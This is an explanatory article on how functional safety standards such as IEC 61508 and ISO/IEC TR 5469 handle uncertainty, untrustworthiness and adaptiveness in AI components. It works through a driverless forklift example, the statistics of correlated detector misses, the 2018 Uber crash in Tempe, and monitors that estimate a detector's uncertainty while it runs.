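# Uncertainty, untrustworthiness and adaptiveness as sources of risk in safety-related AI software

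## What is safety-related software, and where does AI enter it?

Safety-related software carries out a safety function or can make one fail if it malfunctions. A safety function is an action that keeps equipment in a safe state or brings it to one. For example, a press stops when a hand enters it, and a burner shuts off its gas when the flame goes out. Such software runs in factories, lifts, trains, cars and medical devices. Its makers commonly submit it to an independent assessor, who examines one fixed version and decides whether it is safe enough for its stated use.

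The method developed around programs that engineers wrote line by line. It is poorly suited to artificial intelligence (AI) components, whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers often cannot predict how such a component will behave and may have too little evidence to justify relying on it, and some components keep changing after assessment.

### The truck and its safety function

A driverless forklift truck carries pallets along warehouse aisles where people also walk, and it must brake for them. Its moving mass is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, uses both definitions. So does ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in such systems, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence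 — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

A manufacturer can lower the risk in three steps, in a fixed order of preference. The first is to make the truck inherently safer, for instance by limiting its speed. The second is to add guards and protective devices, and the third is to provide warnings and instructions for the people nearby. Functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on the protective systems working correctly, belongs to the second step.

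Suppose the loaded truck travels at 2 metres per second and can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second without shedding its load. It needs v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop once the brakes grip. If sensing, computing and engaging the brakes take half a second, the truck travels another metre before they grip. The protective system must therefore detect a person at least 3 metres ahead, and a careful engineer would add a margin. The safety function might then be: when a person is in the truck's path within 4 metres, cut the drive and have the brakes gripping within half a second.

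A laser scanner can do this without any AI. The truck stops for anything the scanner detects ahead, whether a person or a cardboard box. The unnecessary stops waste time. A camera with a trained model could prevent many of them by distinguishing people from objects, but the safety of everyone in the aisle would then depend on the model making that distinction correctly.

### Random and systematic failure

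The braking function can fail in two ways that engineers treat differently. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment, such as when a relay sticks or a memory cell flips. Across many relays the failure rate is fairly steady, so engineers can estimate it. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing or the procedures, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer typed 40 metres where the specification had 4, every truck with that software has the error. A spare computer running the same code would repeat it, and only a change to the design removes it.

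IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates continuously or often, such as the truck's braking, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed, so a needless stop does not count.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Fewer than one dangerous failure in |
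|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |

Braking that only just met SIL 2 would fail dangerously about once in a million hours of operation, or about 114 years of continuous use. A fleet of a hundred trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, accumulates half a million hours annually, so it would have about one such failure every two years. Whether the failure hurt anyone would depend on whether someone was in the aisle at the time.

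Engineers can calculate the hardware's contribution to these figures from the failure rates of its parts. Software has no comparable rates because it does not wear out. It fails when an input reaches a defect, and how often that happens depends on defects nobody has found yet. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for software instead of a number. The entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* at DIN, the German standards institute, describes measures and techniques graded by "systematic capability", the software counterpart to the SIL. Higher grades place stricter demands on how people specify, write, review and test the code. According to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, one aim of the standard's third edition is to clarify the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that a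 component achieves.

So a claim that software is "SIL 2" means that its developers worked in the way the standard lays down for that level. Nobody has normally watched the software run for millions of hours. The link between good practice and few failures rests on long experience with one kind of software, and that experience carries over poorly to a component that nobody wrote in the ordinary sense. (Statistical testing could supply a measured failure rate, though the necessary test hours climb steeply with each level.)

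With AI, the truck's designers also have to consider a kind of failure they could once largely ignore. The model may fail to detect a worker in a grey coat against a grey wall even when the camera works and the code contains no error. Car makers have one standard for such shortfalls in performance, ISO 21448, and another for faults in hardware and design, ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends this framework to AI by allocating AI-related safety requirements to the AI system within the ordinary development cycle. The equivalent for industrial machines is still unfinished.

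### How a version gets its approval

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a stated version of a product meets stated requirements. The steps leading to it follow a settled order, which for the truck would be roughly as follows.

1. The team carries out a hazard analysis. It lists the ways in which the truck could hurt someone and estimates, for each, how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is and whether a person could still get out of the way. Suppose the answer is that braking for people must reach SIL 2.
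2. The team writes a specification. This fixes what the function must do (the 4 metres and the half second) and how dependably it must do it.
3. Engineers design the hardware and the software to fit. They may use two computing channels that check each other, and they develop the code with the methods prescribed for the level.
4. Other people verify each step against the one before it: the design against the specification, the code against the design. At the end they validate the finished truck against its safety requirements, with dummies in the aisle, dim lighting and heavy loads.
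5. The manufacturer assembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the truck is safe enough for a stated use. It ties each hazard to a function, and each function to the tests and reviews that support it.
6. An independent assessor examines the argument and the evidence and approves one version. The certificate identifies the hardware and the release of the software.
7. When the manufacturer later wants to change something, its engineers first carry out an impact analysis. They work out which requirements, modules and tests the change touches, go back to the earliest step affected and repeat the work from there.

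*IEC 61508-3:2010*, the software part of the standard, requires developers to specify the software safety functions and follow set activities in each phase of the life cycle, according to IECEE's abstract (2010). It also covers modifications and support tools (IEC, 2010). The independent assessors are often companies such as the German TÜVs. Gofore (2025), a technology consultancy, notes that people sometimes call their assessments "safety certification", although IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive. Compliance therefore gives no automatic presumption that a machine meets European law, but industry still relies heavily on the standard.

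A product relies heavily on the seventh step over its life. The step works for handwritten code because an engineer can follow a changed line to the functions that call it and repeat only the tests the change could affect. This assumes that changes are few, that somebody decided on each one, and that their effects are limited enough for a person to trace.

### What a trained model is

An AI component's behaviour comes from training. The truck's person detector, for example, uses a model that is a long formula, f(x; θ), where x is a camera image and θ is the set of parameters, perhaps several million numbers. The formula gives a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person, and the truck brakes if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the engineers. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer people but causes more needless stops.

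Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Engineers gather images, and people label each one "person" or "no person". A training program runs the images through the formula, measures the average error L(θ) against the labels, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. After many thousands of such steps, the error on the training images is low. The formula does not show whether the error will also be low on the images the truck encounters in a particular warehouse.

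TR 5469 separates the model from its parameters for this reason. The code that evaluates the formula resembles any other software library, and existing standards can deal with it. The parameters encode what a person looks like, and how hard they are to assess depends on how many there are and what they mean. Suppose the truck also predicts its stopping distance from speed and load, using a simple formula with two learned coefficients. An engineer can check both numbers against the physics of braking and then treat the formula like conventional engineering. Engineers cannot check the several million parameters of a neural network this way, and TR 5469 calls finding other ways to assess such a network a major challenge.

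After training, the manufacturer can freeze the model so that its parameters stay fixed during operation. A frozen detector normally returns the same score for the same image. If the manufacturer later retrains it in the laboratory and issues new parameters, the new version can go through impact analysis like any other change, even though retraining may alter every parameter.

If the truck instead learned in operation, it would adjust θ itself from the images it collects in the aisles, and no release or date would mark where the approved version ended. TR 5469 states in its introduction that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, because the behaviour moves progressively away from what people tested. Software can also change itself by rewriting its rules or its code. Software that changes in any of these ways is commonly called "self-evolving", although there is a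 dispute over whether the term in EU machinery law also covers models that are frozen after training.

### Three ways in

AI is most visible inside the safety function. In the truck, the person detector sits between the camera and the brakes, so if it misses a person, the truck does not brake.

AI also enters through the development environment, the tools engineers use to specify, write, build and test software. The braking controller might be ordinary code with no model in it, but an AI assistant may have drafted that code or the tests that were supposed to catch its errors. The assistant's mistakes may remain in the truck's software after delivery, even though the assistant itself is not on the truck.

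The last, less obvious route is through development tools, which have no safety role themselves and need not contain any AI. A script resizes the camera images before training, a labelling tool stores the labels "person" and "no person", and a converter compresses the trained model to fit the truck's small processor. Together these programs produce the detector, although none of them controls the brakes and their developers may never have heard of IEC 61508. If the script crops the bottom of each image, the model may never learn to recognise a crouching worker.

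The standards cover these routes unevenly. A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508-3, which BSI, the British standards body, presented for comment, applies the term "safety-related software" to any software that forms part of a safety-related system or that people use to develop one. That wording includes the AI assistant and arguably the resizing script. TR 5469 lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, AI used to design and develop safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control. The third is a remedy, such as a laser scanner that stops the truck whatever the model computes. Production software is not listed as a separate subject, but a later clause on "technology elements" names training frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, along with compilers and libraries, and brings every element involved in creating or running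 a model into the safety considerations. The principle is sound, but it covers an enormous amount of software, since a modern training framework contains far more code than a truck's braking controller and nobody developed it to a safety standard.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 provides a grid for deciding how to treat each use of AI. One axis is the usage level, which describes where the AI is used and what it can affect. The truck examples illustrate TR 5469's definitions but do not come from it.

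| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example in the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-relevant system; automated decisions possible | The person detector triggers the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety-relevant system; no automated decisions | A model looks for early signs of brake wear and reports them |
| B1 | Only in development; the resulting function can make automated decisions | An assistant drafts the braking code |
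| B2 | Only in development; the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | An assistant drafts the code of a brake-wear display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner sends the truck through busier or quieter aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of sufficient segregation | A model on a separate computer forecasts battery replacement |

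Electronic separation alone does not place software at level D. A route planner can run on its own computer, with no wire to the brakes, and still belong at level C, because it alters how often people step in front of the truck and therefore how often the brakes must act.

The other axis is the technology class. Class I covers AI that people can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements, methods and techniques that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which developers cannot identify such measures. Parts of a single component can fall into different classes. For example, the C++ libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model on top is more likely Class II or III.

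For Class I, engineers apply the existing standards. For Class II at levels A1 to C, they apply an "appropriate set of requirements", which combines existing concepts of risk reduction with the additional methods the report surveys. For Class III at those levels, the report offers no requirements because it had identified no adequate set of properties and methods when it was published. At level D, the existing concepts are enough for every class. The truck's person detector is at level A1, so whether it can go ahead depends on whether it is Class II or Class III.

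The grid's footnotes contain its most important rule for software that changes itself. At levels A1 to C, software may learn only offline, during development, and only level D allows learning in operation. Read literally, this would prevent both the truck's detector and the route planner from learning in operation. The report's later discussion of adaptability is less strict. It calls for very careful consideration before systems that change their own behaviour are used at levels A to C, because they can deviate from their specification and are difficult to validate. A manufacturer could quote either passage, but neither is binding, because the document is a technical report and presents the grid as an example.

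André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, criticised both axes while the report was still a draft. (KAN is a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation; both authors work at the research institute of the German statutory accident insurers.) They wrote that usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A detector on a light cart at walking pace and one on a five-tonne truck would both be A1. They also objected that assignment to a technology class depends only on compliance with existing or future safety standards, not on the particular features of the technology. This criterion is close to circular, because the report was written to address how little existing standards cover AI.

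The complaint about usage levels has a partial answer. The SIL already expresses how much risk the application carries, so a usage level only needs to record the AI's position, provided that engineers use the two together. The report weakens this defence by presenting its grid as an overview of relative levels of functional safety risk, because the grid cannot show those levels without the SIL.

The complaint about classes is harder to answer. In the published text, whether a technology belongs to Class II depends on whether methods exist to achieve certain desired properties. A later clause lists typical properties, including explainability and the complexity of the environment, so features of the technology do enter indirectly. But an engineer who wants to know whether a given neural network is Class II or Class III learns only that it depends on whether adequate methods exist, which is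 what the engineer wanted to find out. Steimers and Bömer thought the clause on properties would be a better tool for judging technologies. That seems right for the truck's detector, because a designer learns more from knowing that the warehouse is cluttered and the model opaque than from the label "Class II".

### The unfinished successor

The planned successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, which can set requirements where a technical report only informs. Its first part contains the requirements. According to DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence*, that part covers AI within a safety-related function, conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI, and the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. The case for the project, published by BSI, lists autonomous mobile robots among the systems where AI is beginning to take on safety-critical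 work, so the project's sponsors had machines like a warehouse truck in mind.

Progress on ISO/IEC TS 22440 has been slow. The committee deleted the original single-document project on 6 May 2024, according to *ISO/IEC WD TS 22440* from the Serbian standards institute ISS. It registered the first part of a multi-part series on the same day, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*, so the deletion was a restructuring. The third part, which contains examples of application, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. When the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore gave a webinar on the series on 30 June 2026, with a voting member of the responsible working group as speaker, it still warned that the content might change.

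Standards are usually late, so delay alone would prove little. But exida, a functional safety consultancy, writes in the abstract of a talk on the series that the work has taken longer than people expected, and that it is unclear whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial methods are still missing. This is one consultancy's view, but it is consistent with the empty Class III column in TR 5469.

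The parent standard, IEC 61508, is also being revised. The vote on the hardware part of its third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma still lists that part as in development. The software part reached its final draft in June, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3* from the Albanian standards directorate DPS. The 61508 Association expects the whole edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A manufacturer who wants to certify the truck's detector at the end of 2026 therefore has a software standard from 2010 with little guidance on AI, a technical report that sets no requirements, and a specification still in draft.

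### Uncertainty, untrustworthiness and adaptiveness

The three weaknesses that AI brings into this process often occur together, and people often speak of them as one. They need separate definitions because their remedies differ.

Uncertainty is lack of knowledge about what a component will do, what conditions it will meet in use, or how good the evidence about it is. A component is untrustworthy when the evidence does not justify the reliance placed on it. This depends on the component's role, so the same detector can be trustworthy in one role and untrustworthy in another. Adaptiveness is software's ability to change its own behaviour after people have assessed it.

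A truck might have a person detector that only switches on a warning light, while a laser scanner handles the braking. The detector is uncertain because nobody can list the images in which it will fail. It is not untrustworthy, though, because very little depends on its output and modest test results are enough to justify using it for the light. It also does not adapt, because its model is frozen.

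Suppose the manufacturer now connects a different frozen detector directly to the brakes. Thorough tests have shown that it never responds to people lying on the floor, and the engineers know this is because the camera's field of view ends too high. There is little uncertainty about this failure, but the detector is still untrustworthy because the evidence shows that it cannot do what the people in the aisle rely on it to do. More testing would not fix this, so the manufacturer has to move the camera or rely on the detector for less.

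Adaptiveness can also occur without the other two. Suppose that the truck measures its stopping distance at the start of each shift and uses the result to update the distance at which it begins to brake. This braking distance is initially 4 metres, and the software can only set it between 4 and 6 metres. Engineers analysed and tested the whole range before approval, including the effect of earlier braking on the trucks behind. The truck's behaviour can therefore change after the assessment, but only within the range that the engineers assessed.

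A detector that retrains itself each night on the day's images would combine all three sources of risk. Its next behaviour is unknown, it was tested with parameters it no longer has, and it changes without anyone deciding that it should. The three also affect one another. Uncertainty is the most common reason why evidence falls short, and adaptiveness makes evidence out of date. The evidence for a frozen model can also become outdated if the warehouse changes, and new lighting may be enough to cause this.

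André Steimers and Moritz Schneider, of the same accident insurers' institute, classify the risks differently in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022). They drew up a list by comparing AI with classical software and using research into trustworthy AI. They then checked it against fatal accidents, found that it omitted hardware, and added it. Their taxonomy has two blocks. The first covers ethical aspects: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The second covers factors that affect reliability and robustness, and therefore directly affect safety: the complexity of the task and its environment, explainability, security, hardware, and the maturity of the technology.

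Steimers and Schneider's headings mostly name features of a system or its surroundings, whereas uncertainty and untrustworthiness describe the state of people's knowledge about it. The features they list can therefore be causes of either one. A complex environment creates uncertainty because, as they point out, designers often cannot define its boundaries completely. Poor explainability and immature technology make good evidence harder to obtain, which makes a component untrustworthy for a demanding role. Adaptiveness has no heading in their taxonomy. TR 5469, whose list of properties overlaps heavily with theirs, treats it in a single paragraph under automation and control. It fits poorly there because a system's level of automation doesn't determine whether it adapts. For example, a fully self-driving truck can use a frozen model, while a system that only advises a human driver can modify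 itself every night.

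## What is uncertain about an AI component inside a safety function?

People can still know too little about a person detector even if it is frozen after approval and its code contains no errors. Whether the brakes engage when a worker steps into the aisle depends on the surroundings, the camera, the specification, the training images, the model and its score, and each adds some uncertainty. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that designers often choose machine learning because the inputs are too complex, incomplete and noisy for conventional methods, but the learned model then introduces uncertainties of its own.

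### From the aisle to the brakes

Nobody can list everything that will appear in a warehouse, even though it is tidier than a street. Rueß and Burton call such surroundings an open context, meaning that people cannot describe them fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. The camera also gives an imperfect view of these surroundings, because lens flare can distort the image, dust can dull it, and a stack of pallets can hide half a person.

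The specification is also incomplete. The truck must brake when a person is in its path within 4 metres, but it is unclear whether "a person" includes an arm reaching out between two shelves or a worker behind a clear plastic curtain. Everyone involved would want the truck to brake for the arm, but this requirement is not in any document.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) adopts an earlier definition of the semantic gap as the gap between intended and specified functionality, which arises when people's unstated and ambiguous intentions are more varied than the written specification. The paper gives three causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the environment, the complexity and unpredictability of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from humans to the system. For example,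 a human driver who sees an arm knows it belongs to a person, but the designers of an automatic truck have to provide for that case in advance.

Training moves the semantic gap into the data but does not close it. The people who label the images decide whether an arm alone is a "person", and thousands of such decisions form the specification the model learns from. The images also omit some cases. TR 5469 warns that a model is incorrect if its training data do not cover important cases, and that adding examples of common cases can steer it away from rare but real ones. Training minimises the average error, so if the manufacturer adds a million pictures of workers in orange vests, the few pictures of workers in grey coats count for less.

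The trained model must then deal with images that were not in the training set. Burton and Herd distinguish a lack of generalisation, where the model reacts unpredictably to something new, from a lack of robustness, where it gives different outputs for similar inputs. Rueß and Burton cite attacks that fool a network by altering a single pixel. They also note that training is a search with random elements, so a network can give a wrong answer even for an image it was trained on. (For the same reason, two training runs on the same images can produce models that fail on different people.)

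Finally, Burton and Herd caution that the model's score may not indicate the actual probability that it is correct. Training does not guarantee that a score of 0.95 means a 95% probability that a person is there.

### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

More data would reduce only some of these uncertainties. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, sort them into three kinds and illustrate them with a universe that seems to contain only two planets. An observer who records the planets' positions many times can state the probability of finding a planet in a given region, but within that model its position at a particular moment remains a matter of chance. This is aleatory uncertainty. The recorded frequencies also differ from the true probabilities. That difference is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that the observer is aware of and can reduce with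 more observations. Then the planets start to move in ways that contradict the predictions, because there is a third planet. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility of such a surprise, which arises when the model omits something relevant without its users knowing.

All three kinds of uncertainty occur in the truck. Camera noise makes the score for a motionless worker fluctuate from frame to frame, which is aleatory uncertainty. The engineers know they have few images of crouching workers, so the miss rate for crouching is epistemically uncertain, and they can collect more. The third kind could arise if a newly polished floor shows upside-down reflections of people, which nobody on the team has thought of.

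Earlier classifications usually had only the first two kinds. Gansch and Adee add the third because it needs different remedies, although they concede that its boundary with epistemic uncertainty is blurred. Redundant sensors and models that report their own uncertainty can help against known gaps but are of little use against surprises, because designers can build in only what they know about. For surprises, Gansch and Adee recommend observing the system in use. Where possible, they prefer to prevent uncertainty with simple architectures and a restricted operating environment.

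Aleatory uncertainty is irreducible only for a given choice of model. If engineers record only whether the detector missed a person, the misses look random, but also recording what each person wore may reveal a cause for some of them.

### Uncertainty about the safety argument

Besides doubts about the truck, there are doubts about the case for its safety. Burton and Herd call this assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence that the argument is complete and valid. They express the requirement on a learned model M as a contract. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output must satisfy the guarantees G. For the truck, A might be that the lights are on and the lens is clean, and G that the score exceeds the threshold whenever a person is within 4 metres. No realistic model fulfils this for every input, so the practical requirement is a low enough probability of breaking it:

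P( G(i, M(i)) is false | A(i) is true ) ≤ the acceptable failure rate

This probability depends on how often each input occurs in operation, which nobody knows exactly. Engineers estimate it from n test inputs:

λ = (test inputs that break the guarantee) / n

The estimate gives every test input equal weight. Burton and Herd's "assurance gap" is the unknown difference between λ and the failure rate in use.

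Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of standing workers and 20% of crouching ones. If one test image in 1,000 shows someone crouching, λ is 0.12%. In a warehouse where staff pick goods from the floor and one image in 50 shows someone crouching, the true rate is 0.50%, about four times as high. Adding test images in the original proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

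To separate such problems, Burton and Herd use a hierarchy of uncertainty from Dow (2012). The truck examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example in the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because the world itself varies | The score for a motionless worker fluctuates |
| 2 | A probability estimated from the evidence | The miss rate is 0.12%, within a confidence interval |
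| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The test images may show too few crouching workers |
| 4 | The structure that produces the outcomes | Nobody knows which features of a scene cause misses |

Statistics can deal with levels 1 and 2. At level 3 people have to use subjective probabilities or similar tools, and at level 4 they rely largely on qualitative judgement. A safety case can therefore contain a very narrow confidence interval even when the people who wrote it do not know whether the tests covered the right things.

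Burton and Herd apply the scheme to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. One of its most serious weaknesses is an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian, which can amount to ignorance at level 4. They suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, restricting the environment more tightly, and continuing to gather evidence in use. If the truck brakes for every obstacle, it will stop needlessly, as with the laser scanner, so the manufacturer gains certainty but loses some of the performance that made the camera attractive.

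They argue that a convincing safety case for a complex system is possible only if engineers acknowledge the uncertainties and restrict the conditions of use to compensate for the remaining risk. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, take this further. They analyse what causes uncertainty in assurance arguments for autonomous systems and identify extensions to conventional assurance that could bring such systems closer to the integrity of conventional ones. They claim only that combining the extensions in one framework may go some way towards reducing the gaps.

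Another line of work tries to calculate the confidence that an argument deserves. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

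b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

In subjective logic, 98 successful test runs and no failures give a belief (b) of 0.98 and an uncertainty (u) of 0.02. Separate opinions cover the step from evidence to conclusion, so doubt about whether the tests are relevant also affects the argument's top-level claim.

Users of the method must also judge whether two bodies of evidence are independent. If the truck passes a second series of 98 runs in a different warehouse, the evidence adds up and u falls to about 0.01. If the second series took place in the same aisles with the same staff, the evidence should be combined by something closer to averaging, and u stays at 0.02. Burton and Herd objected in 2023 that numerical confidence methods are themselves subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement. That objection still applies to the newer method, although the method makes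 the judgements easier to find and challenge.

### Five verification problems

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 lists five reasons why evidence about a learned model is hard to obtain.

1. There is no specification in advance. The selection of training data and the error measure take its place, so an assessor cannot trace a particular behaviour to a written requirement.
2. Behaviours are not separable. In conventional software, engineers usually design a mitigation for each risk and test it by itself. If they add images of crouching workers to a training set, they cannot be sure of the effect, and the images may disturb what the model learned about everyone else.
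3. Test coverage is limited. In conventional software, the structure of the problem corresponds to some extent to the structure of the code, which makes testing efficient. Most data-driven models lack this correspondence, so many established techniques work poorly or not at all.
4. The outputs seem unpredictable or probabilistic, although the algorithm is deterministic.
5. Operating conditions drift away from those in the training data, and updating the software to follow them is a major undertaking where safety is involved.

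The lack of separable behaviours does particular damage to impact analysis, because the honest answer to what a retraining touches may be "everything".

The entry on unpredictability mixes randomness with lack of knowledge, which Gansch and Adee treat separately. People cannot predict a frozen detector's misses because they do not know enough about the model. The algorithm is deterministic, so the misses are not random in the way a relay's failure is. An engineer who treats this ignorance as chance may multiply probabilities as if the misses were independent, and the result can be wrong by a very large factor.

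### Ten misses in a row

Suppose the truck's camera takes 20 frames a second and the detector misses a person in 0.1% of them. One missed frame hardly matters, since the next comes a twentieth of a second later. Ten missed frames in a row last half a second, during which the truck travels 1 metre, the whole margin between the 4 metres in the specification and the 3 metres the truck needs to stop.

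If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be (10⁻³)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰ per encounter, far lower than any safety standard requires.

Now suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 the person wears clothing unlike any in the training images, and that the detector misses this person in 90% of frames. Even if the misses within that encounter are independent of each other, the probability of ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Across all encounters this gives

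10⁻⁴ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁵

or about one encounter in 29,000. The result is larger than the first by a factor of more than 10²⁵. The average miss rate has risen only from 0.100% to 0.109%, a difference that a tester could easily overlook.

In general, if the miss rate p varies between encounters, the probability of n misses in a row is the average of pⁿ, which can be far greater than the nth power of the average p. Raising p to the tenth power makes the ordinary encounters negligible and leaves almost all the risk with the few people whom the detector handles badly. Better average accuracy may not help them. If the manufacturer halved the ordinary miss rate to 0.05%, the average would fall by nearly half, but the probability of ten misses in a row would stay at 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Using twenty frames instead of ten would only reduce the probability to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

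If the truck meets 20 people an hour, and each run of ten misses counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 700 times the upper limit for SIL 2. The one encounter in 10,000 and the 90% are both invented, and nobody knows the equivalent numbers for a real detector. A test that reports only the average miss rate cannot supply them, which is why the unknown dependence between errors matters more than average accuracy.

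There is good evidence that misses cluster on particular people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared several pedestrian detectors and found that hiding any joint of the body significantly raised the miss rate, with the worst effects when the lower body was hidden. A low pallet can hide the lower body of a worker behind it in frame after frame. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the object-tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Engineers assessing such a system need to know how often fourteen misses occur in a row, which they cannot work out from the miss rate for single frames.

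### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

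Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) produced the classification "other", meaning an unknown object. The label then alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other", became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, returned to "other" at 1.5 and to "bicycle" at 1.2. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

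The unstable labels need not have been fatal. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it ignored those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore kept predicting that Herzberg was stationary or moving along the neighbouring lane, while she was walking across the road. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away from her and travelling at 20 metres per second. Even within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

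The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer stop within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had not provided for hard braking to lessen an unavoidable collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

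The design relied on a human operator to fill these gaps, but the operator was looking down towards a mobile phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit testing the cars had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan.

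The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and poor safeguards against complacency as contributing factors. The case also bears on AI because the operator was the main protection against a system whose limitations Uber expected, and the NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from those limitations. The uncertainties made one another worse. The system could not settle on a label for what it had detected, a design rule made it lose information each time the label changed, and nobody had good grounds for believing that a lone operator would stay alert.

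One crash cannot show how often such combinations occur, but it does show that some of the uncertainty was reducible. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. Fortune reported that the company told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The engineers had studied this crash in detail by then, so the claim is only weak evidence of how the software would handle situations they had not foreseen.

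### Estimating uncertainty during operation

Uber delayed braking because its engineers did not trust the system's alarms. A dependable estimate of the system's uncertainty while it is running would make it easier to decide whether to delay braking, because the vehicle could slow down whenever the estimate was high.

The obvious measure of a detector's uncertainty is its own score. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. If only 70 are correct, the gap is 0.2. A common error measure averages these gaps over all ranges of scores. Engineers can correct the scores after training, for example by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant, called a temperature, before converting them into scores. They choose the constant using data similar to the training data.

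*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) reports that modern 3D object detectors remain poorly calibrated, and that the standard corrections fail when conditions change, for instance in heavy rain or snow. A correction based on a constant adjusts every input in the same way, however unusual the input is. The paper's method measures how closely each candidate object resembles the objects that the detector correctly found in training, and adjusts the correction accordingly. It consistently outperformed the standard corrections on a camera-based and a laser-based detector, in both familiar and altered conditions. But this calibration applies only to objects that the detector reports. The dangerous case for the truck is a person whom the detector misses, and then there is no score to correct.

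Detecting misses is much harder. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that reads the internal activity of a frozen laser-based detector over four successive frames and estimates whether the detector has just missed something. They tested it on 6,019 frames of recorded driving. In 15% of them, the detector had missed at least one road user in a 50-metre corridor ahead of the car. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen frame with a miss a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

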